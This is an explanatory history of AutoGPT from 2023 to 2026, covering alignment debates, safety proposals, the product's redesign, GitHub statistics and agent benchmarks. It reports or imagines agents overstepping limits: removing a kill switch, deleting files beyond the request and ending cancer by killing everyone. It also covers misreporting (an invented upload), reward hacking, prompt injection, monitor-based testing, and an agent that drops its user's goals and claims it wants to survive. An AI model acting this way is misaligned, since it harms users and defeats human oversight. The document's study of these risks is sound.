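Seth Herd (2023), who approached AI through cognitive psychology and neuroscience, wrote in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that ChaosGPT had given him his first visceral fear of AI destroying humanity, and that it would get smarter with every improvement in models and scaffolds. But AutoGPT's design also gave him hope. Such agents took their goals and wrote their plans in English, so people could read what they were planning, and users could add ethical goals. For example, users could ask an agent to make money selling shoes and also make the world a better place, and require it to check with them before doing anything that might hurt someone.

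Herd did not think this solved alignment. Someone could still choose a bad goal, and a suggestion to give agents the overall goal of reducing suffering alarmed him. A commenter pointed out that painlessly killing everyone would achieve that goal. An agent could also misinterpret a good goal, or lose track of it while dividing the work into smaller and smaller tasks.

Another commenter tried to measure the risk of misinterpretation. They described an AI assistant that ends cancer, as asked, by killing all life on Earth, then asked GPT-3 whether the assistant had satisfied the request. The commenter read two of its four answers as yes. Someone else ran the test four times on the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT and got more ambiguous answers, all of which GPT-4 then classified as no. Eight answers are far too few to establish a rate, but the test is relevant because AutoGPT relied on the model's own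 judgement of whether an action served the goal. The commenter who devised it worried that an agent's log could be full of warnings while one crude check kept approving the next step.

The most direct objection to Herd was that people can undo a model's training. GPT-4 handled ethical goals well partly because OpenAI had trained it to, and someone with a copy of an open model could remove such behavior with further training. Herd replied that he was recommending ethical goals in addition to that training. Adding those goals helps users who want a well-behaved agent, but it doesn't stop someone from building another ChaosGPT.

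Commenters also doubted that agents would keep planning in readable English, since a private shorthand might be more efficient. Even readable English can be misleading. Piltch's agent, for example, referred to an upload that had never happened.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed a similar argument in more detail in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. Developers often train an AI by rewarding it with a score, and the AI may learn to raise the score without doing the job. In one experiment, an AI learning a boat-racing game circled the same targets for points and never finished the race. An agent built on a language model can instead store its goal as a sentence, alongside its beliefs and plans, which makes its behaviour easier to direct and explain. They argued that such agents should lower the chance of humanity permanently losing control of an advanced AI, which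 an earlier estimate put at about 10%, by roughly a factor of ten. Their estimate excludes disasters that people cause on purpose, so it leaves out the case of ChaosGPT, and an agent that faithfully follows instructions in English is more dangerous when its user intends harm.

### Who could stop an agent

Some people took comfort from AutoGPT's dependence on OpenAI. One commenter imagined a future version that broke into a cluster of computers, or tricked technicians by email, while pursuing some other goal. In this scenario, OpenAI could stop it by cutting off its API access. The public would be frightened, governments would take the risk seriously, and nearly everyone would survive. The commenter did not want such a disaster, but thought that if one had to happen, it would be better coming from this kind of agent than from one running on an open model, which no company could switch off.

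This reasoning was sound for the AutoGPT of April 2023, but it was a poor basis for long-term confidence. OpenAI would have to notice the misuse in time, and users were already asking for AutoGPT to support models that ran on their own computers. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that free, open models as capable as GPT-4 might eventually power these agents, and such models have since appeared.

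Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought agents could be much more powerful than language models alone, and found it "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control". He considered large accidental bills the most immediate risk. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that agents planned badly and repeated their mistakes, but called them a step toward dangerous autonomous AI because they reduced human oversight. Mowshowitz would have agreed with most of this, but he thought the step was safer to take early, with a weak model.

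### What AutoGPT's community did about safety

People streamed their first attempts with AutoGPT around the clock in a voice channel on its Discord server. One visitor said the most common trial task was "make paperclips", and did not know "whether to laugh or facepalm". The task is a joke about a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all of Earth's resources and kills everyone as a side effect.

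Others proposed safeguards. One of Mowshowitz's readers submitted code for a "kill switch" to the project and wrote about how language models might power worms, programs that spread by copying themselves between computers. Another reader pointed out that a capable agent might find the switch and remove it. Any agents it had created would also need switches, and would have to shut down when their parent did. Herd suggested the simpler precaution of making an agent track its spending and check with the user once it reached a limit.

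By autumn, AutoGPT's developers were discussing safety in public. *The Future of Work*, a conference talk (Richards and Naihin, 2023), covered prompt injection, in which an agent reads malicious text on a web page and obeys it as an instruction. Silen Naihin, one of the project's engineers, said this problem "will always be there". He also described failures that involved no attacker. In one case, someone asked an open-source agent to delete all files of one type in a particular folder, and it deleted every file of that type on the laptop.

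Naihin said that businesses would need a success rate of 100%, because a single bad email could lose a contract. He also said that agents would need full access to a computer to do everything a person can. These demands are hard to reconcile, because if agents will always be vulnerable to prompt injection, none that reads the open web can be completely reliable, and wider access increases the damage when one fails.

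*Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson et al., 2023) proposed having a second language model check an agent's actions during tests on the open internet and stop the test if an action looked unsafe.

### How the predictions turned out

Several of Mowshowitz's forecasts held up well, though he had expected them to look silly, probably by the end of May 2023. He correctly predicted that AutoGPT and similar programs would remain severely limited in the short term and would not produce a string of major accomplishments or major incidents. He also predicted that prompt injection would be a major problem, and within about six months AutoGPT's own team was saying so on stage.

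His dates were less accurate. He predicted that by the end of 2023 people would have "set loose" agents on the internet that nobody could control or shut down, but there is no known case from that year. He expected a popular game populated by language-model characters within a year and thought such worlds would become the best-known use of virtual reality, but neither happened. He guessed that agents would have their first economically important effects in about a year, or sooner if a model like GPT-4.5 arrived, which was probably also too early.

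Herd had predicted an internet full of bots "thinking up and doing stuff" within a year. Around the end of 2024, he wrote that progress had been slower than he expected and that he was not sure agents had changed the alignment landscape. He had overestimated how well models could reason step by step without special training. Agents had also struggled to read web pages until they could process the pages as images, which fits the many AutoGPT runs that got stuck while browsing. He still thought agents built on language models would probably be the first dangerous form of general AI.

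Herd had also become less confident that goals written in English would remain stable. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025) describes an imagined agent sorting product reviews for a user. To check that each task is worthwhile, the agent asks what larger goal it serves, and eventually asks why it follows the user's goals at all. It might conclude that it should simply be helpful, or that keeping people from harm means forcing them to be safe. Herd thought that monitoring an agent's written reasoning would help, but probably not permanently. His evidence was thin. He cited reports of long conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to have the goal of surviving, but he found no study that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its own goals.

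## How interest faded, and where the project and subreddit stand in December 2026

By the summer of 2023, AutoGPT's developers were receiving more code from volunteers than they could check. At one point, a proposed change arrived every two hours. Richards and Naihin explained in their conference talk that autumn that the team could not tell which changes made the agent better, and that finding out by hand took time and money.

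### A benchmark, a hackathon and $12 million

The developers responded by building a benchmark, a set of tasks that software could mark. They ran it on several open-source agents, and the success rate rose from 35% to 55% during August 2023. Naihin told the audience that he wouldn't put the graph in a research paper because the results were "very noisy". AutoGPT's poor performance on the GAIA test that November justified his caution.

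The team also released the Forge, a template for building agents, and a graphical interface for running them. Both used the Agent Protocol, a standard for passing tasks to an agent and getting results back. Any agent that followed the standard worked with AutoGPT's benchmark and interface, so the project was becoming a toolkit for other people's agents as well as an agent.

*AutoGPT Got 100K Stars and Then What?* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Vibe Agent Making, reports that the AutoGPT team replaced the agent's specialised memory databases, which Xiao had thought excessive, with an ordinary file.

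In the autumn the team held a hackathon with $30,000 in prizes and promised in AutoGPT's README that the best general agent would become "the primary AutoGPT". Evo.ninja, an agent built by another team, took first place. A later version of the README listed it as the current best agent, but it never took over the AutoGPT name.

At the October conference, the team also announced that the venture capital firm Redpoint had invested $12 million. They planned to hire more people and build the world's best open-source generalist agent. Naihin thought programming was the way to get there, and called coding agents "the fundamental agents".

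### From the loop to blocks

In July 2024, less than a year later, AutoGPT's README introduced something quite different, a builder in which users designed an agent as a flowchart by connecting blocks that each performed one action. Richards (2024) announced the full product on 24 September in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*. He defined an agent as "essentially an automated workflow" and noted that it did not have to use AI. A block could send an email, process data, call a language model or choose between two branches of the flowchart.

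One example agent in the July README turned YouTube videos into blog posts. When the user uploaded a video, the agent transcribed it, had a language model write a post from the transcript, and published the result. The original AutoGPT would have asked GPT-4 to propose each step, and on a bad run it might have kept searching Google for ways to transcribe a video. On the Platform, the user sets the order of the steps beforehand, and the model only has to write the post.

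The redesign removed the model's freedom to choose its next step. Agentbrisk, an anonymous review site, called that freedom "both the magic and the chaos" of the old program and found the new one "less flexible but far more predictable". Errors are also less likely to build up in a workflow that relies on the model for a single step.

But the Platform's users now have to plan the steps in advance, although the point of AutoGPT had been to have the model do this. Planning ahead is easy for a task like turning videos into blog posts but much harder for one like finding out why sales have fallen, where each discovery affects what to look at next.

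Richards's announcement did not mention the old loop, so his reasons for dropping it must be partly inferred. He did present the Platform as a solution to problems that had "long hindered widespread adoption of AI", and promised "specific constraints that guarantee reliable and predictable task execution". Users had complained about unreliability since the first weeks, and it is hard to charge a business for an agent that may repeat the same search all night. The team most likely concluded that the loop would not become dependable soon enough to sell.

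### What happened to the original program

The team renamed the old agent AutoGPT Classic and moved it to a separate folder. The *Introduction* in AutoGPT's documentation calls the agent the "former heart of AutoGPT" and warns that the team will not fix its security problems. The Classic README says the experiment "has concluded its initial research phase" and recommends that people interested in autonomous agents look at better-maintained alternatives.

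Anyone can still download the program that earned AutoGPT its GitHub stars, so Vibe Agent Making goes too far in claiming that it no longer exists. But anyone repeating Piltch's or Corin's 2023 tests would have to use a different model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company withdrew the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from its API on 26 March 2026 and scheduled all the remaining versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for removal by 23 October. By 18 November, GPT-4 had disappeared from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with its removal on schedule.

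AutoGPT originally used the MIT License, which lets people do almost anything with the code, including sell it. In 2024, most of the repository kept that licence, but Richards put the new Platform under the Polyform Shield License, which forbids using the code in a competing product. For example, a company can build a writing service that runs an AutoGPT agent in the background, but it cannot sell direct access to the Platform.

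Richards argued that this allowed him to publish server and marketplace code that businesses normally keep secret. Textualization, which maintains its own copy of the old agent as *AutoGPT-Classic*, calls the new licence "proprietary". That is a little harsh for code that anyone can read and run, but the usual definition of open source does not allow a ban on competitors. Richards's company still describes the Platform as open source.

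### The product in late 2026

In November 2026, AutoGPT's home page advertised a team of 33 "AI Experts", with roles such as writing articles for search engines or finding potential customers. An agent called Otto, the "Head of AI", passes work to them. Users explain what they want in ordinary English, with "No workflow canvas required", but they can still use the flowchart builder to set the steps themselves.

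This brings back some of what the team gave up in 2024, since a language model again decides who should do what. But users have more control than they did in 2023. They choose which accounts each Expert can use and how much it can spend before asking for approval, much as Herd suggested after seeing ChaosGPT.

OpenAI moved in the same direction. In 2025 it launched Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing workflows (*Introducing AgentKit*). In June 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the tool from 30 November, and advised customers to write their workflows as code or to use agents in ChatGPT that take instructions in plain language. Users have less reason to draw every step by hand once a model can plan well.

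AutoGPT's *Choose the plan that's right for you* lists a Pro plan at $50 a month and a Max plan at $320, which allows 8.5 times as much use of Otto and the Experts. A plan for teams is "coming soon". Both plans charge extra for workflow runs, which draw on prepaid credit. People can also run the Platform for free on their own computers, but they must pay for any commercial models they use.

The company's recent announcements are mostly about the product. AutoGPT's site has posts about using its agent inside Discord and Telegram, and about why the designers made Otto a lavender clay octopus. The site also compares the Platform with Zapier, Make and n8n, three services for automating routine office work. The staff page still lists Richards as chief executive.

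### What the star count hides

On 1 November 2026, AutoGPT had 187,900 stars and ranked 40th on GitHub, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*. The total has never stopped growing, but its slowing growth suggests that interest faded. The table combines the November 2026 total with the count the team announced in October 2023 and two snapshots from Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. The weekly averages are calculated from these totals, starting from 49,200 stars on 14 April 2023.

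| Period | Stars at the end | New stars per week |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April to early October 2023 | 150,000 | about 4,100 |
| To 25 April 2024 | 161,310 | about 390 |
| To 4 September 2025 | 178,271 | about 240 |
| To 1 November 2026 | 187,900 | about 160 |

About four-fifths of the stars therefore date from the project's first seven months. Most came from people bookmarking the original loop, but the stars now count towards a different product.

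Other GitHub numbers have barely moved. A fork is a user's own copy of a project's code, and making one takes slightly more commitment than giving a project a star. AutoGPT had 45,958 forks in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and about 45,900 in November 2026, although it gained almost 10,000 stars in between. The number of people signed up for GitHub notifications about the project fell from 1,566 in April 2024 to 1,553 in September 2025.

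The project is still active. Star History recorded 54 batches of new code in a week and 868 contributors, up from about 460 in October 2023. AutoGPT also returned to GitHub's daily trending lists several times between August and October 2026. On 7 August it ranked ninth across all programming languages.

None of these figures shows how many people use the Platform. People who pay for the hosted version don't need to visit GitHub, and the company's home page advertises its stars but doesn't give a number of users. Vibe Agent Making cites a 2024 study that found a correlation between stars and downloads of 0.47 for PHP packages and only 0.14 for JavaScript packages, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. AutoGPT is an application, not a package of that kind, so the study can't be used to estimate how far AutoGPT's stars exaggerate its use.

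### r/AutoGPT after the boom

r/AutoGPT had about 22,000 members at the start of December 2026, according to The Hive Index, while AutoGPT's Discord server had about 55,000. The subreddit gained roughly 1,000 members in 2024, 4,000 in 2025 and 3,000 in 2026. If those figures are complete, some 14,000 people had joined by the end of 2023. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the true figure could easily be a thousand or two higher or lower.

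It suggests that the forum gained most of its members during the boom, nearly stopped growing in 2024, and then began growing again. This later growth came after the team had retired the original agent, so many of the newcomers were probably interested in agents generally. The forum gained 853 members in December 2025, but only 125 to 155 a month from February to May 2026.

The subreddit's posts also suggest that its focus is broader than AutoGPT. In The Hive Index's undated sample, "agent" was a topic in 51 posts, "agents" in 30 and "AutoGPT" in 30. Only four posts recommended AutoGPT as a product. The subreddit's description now refers to "AI agents and autonomous automation" and does not mention AutoGPT.

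People mostly came to the forum for help. By the directory's count, 48 posts asked for a solution, 23 asked for advice, 24 shared ideas, and another 29 promoted the poster's own work. The other example in the AutoGPT developers' July 2024 README was a Reddit marketing agent, which looked through comments for people asking about the user's product and replied to them automatically.

### Why interest fell while agents improved

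Disappointment explains much of the early decline. People came to AutoGPT expecting an assistant that could work alone, but for most of them it got stuck in loops and ran up bills. Agents later became far better, but AutoGPT gained little from the improvement because its scaffold was easy to replace.

CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues published in September 2024, shows how easy it is to improve an agent's scaffold. It asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. On the hardest tasks, the agent has to work out how to install and run that code. AutoGPT with GPT-4o solved 6.7% of these. The researchers then adapted AutoGPT's scaffold to the benchmark, and with the same model it solved 21.5%. Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers, has said that improving such agents took "a couple of person-days of effort", according to Vibe Agent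 Making. This suggests that a famous scaffold is not much of an advantage.

The companies that made the models could also build scaffolds to suit them. In December 2025, Kapoor declared CORE-Bench solved after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. That was the score after the researchers corrected mistakes in the marking. The same model had scored 42% in the scaffold they had adapted from AutoGPT. Scaffolds evidently still mattered, but by then users could get a good one directly from the model's developer.

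Naihin's bet on coding agents turned out well, though his company moved towards marketing and office work. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate at that length. That success rate is still well short of the 100% reliability that Naihin thought businesses would need.

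It is nevertheless hard to reconcile with Vibe Agent Making's account of why autonomous agents keep failing. The post attributes the failures to errors that build up over many steps and argues that better models do not remove this limit. But better models make fewer errors at each step and detect more of the ones they do make, which is how they can complete a task as long as 27 hours.

Public enthusiasm for open-source agents returned in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a program that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Like AutoGPT, it began as one developer's free project and spread through demonstrations of an agent acting on its own. But it used much stronger models, and its followers set up their own subreddit, r/clawdbot, named after an earlier version of the program. r/AutoGPT gained only 136 members in February 2026, when OpenClaw's first wave of publicity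 was at its height.
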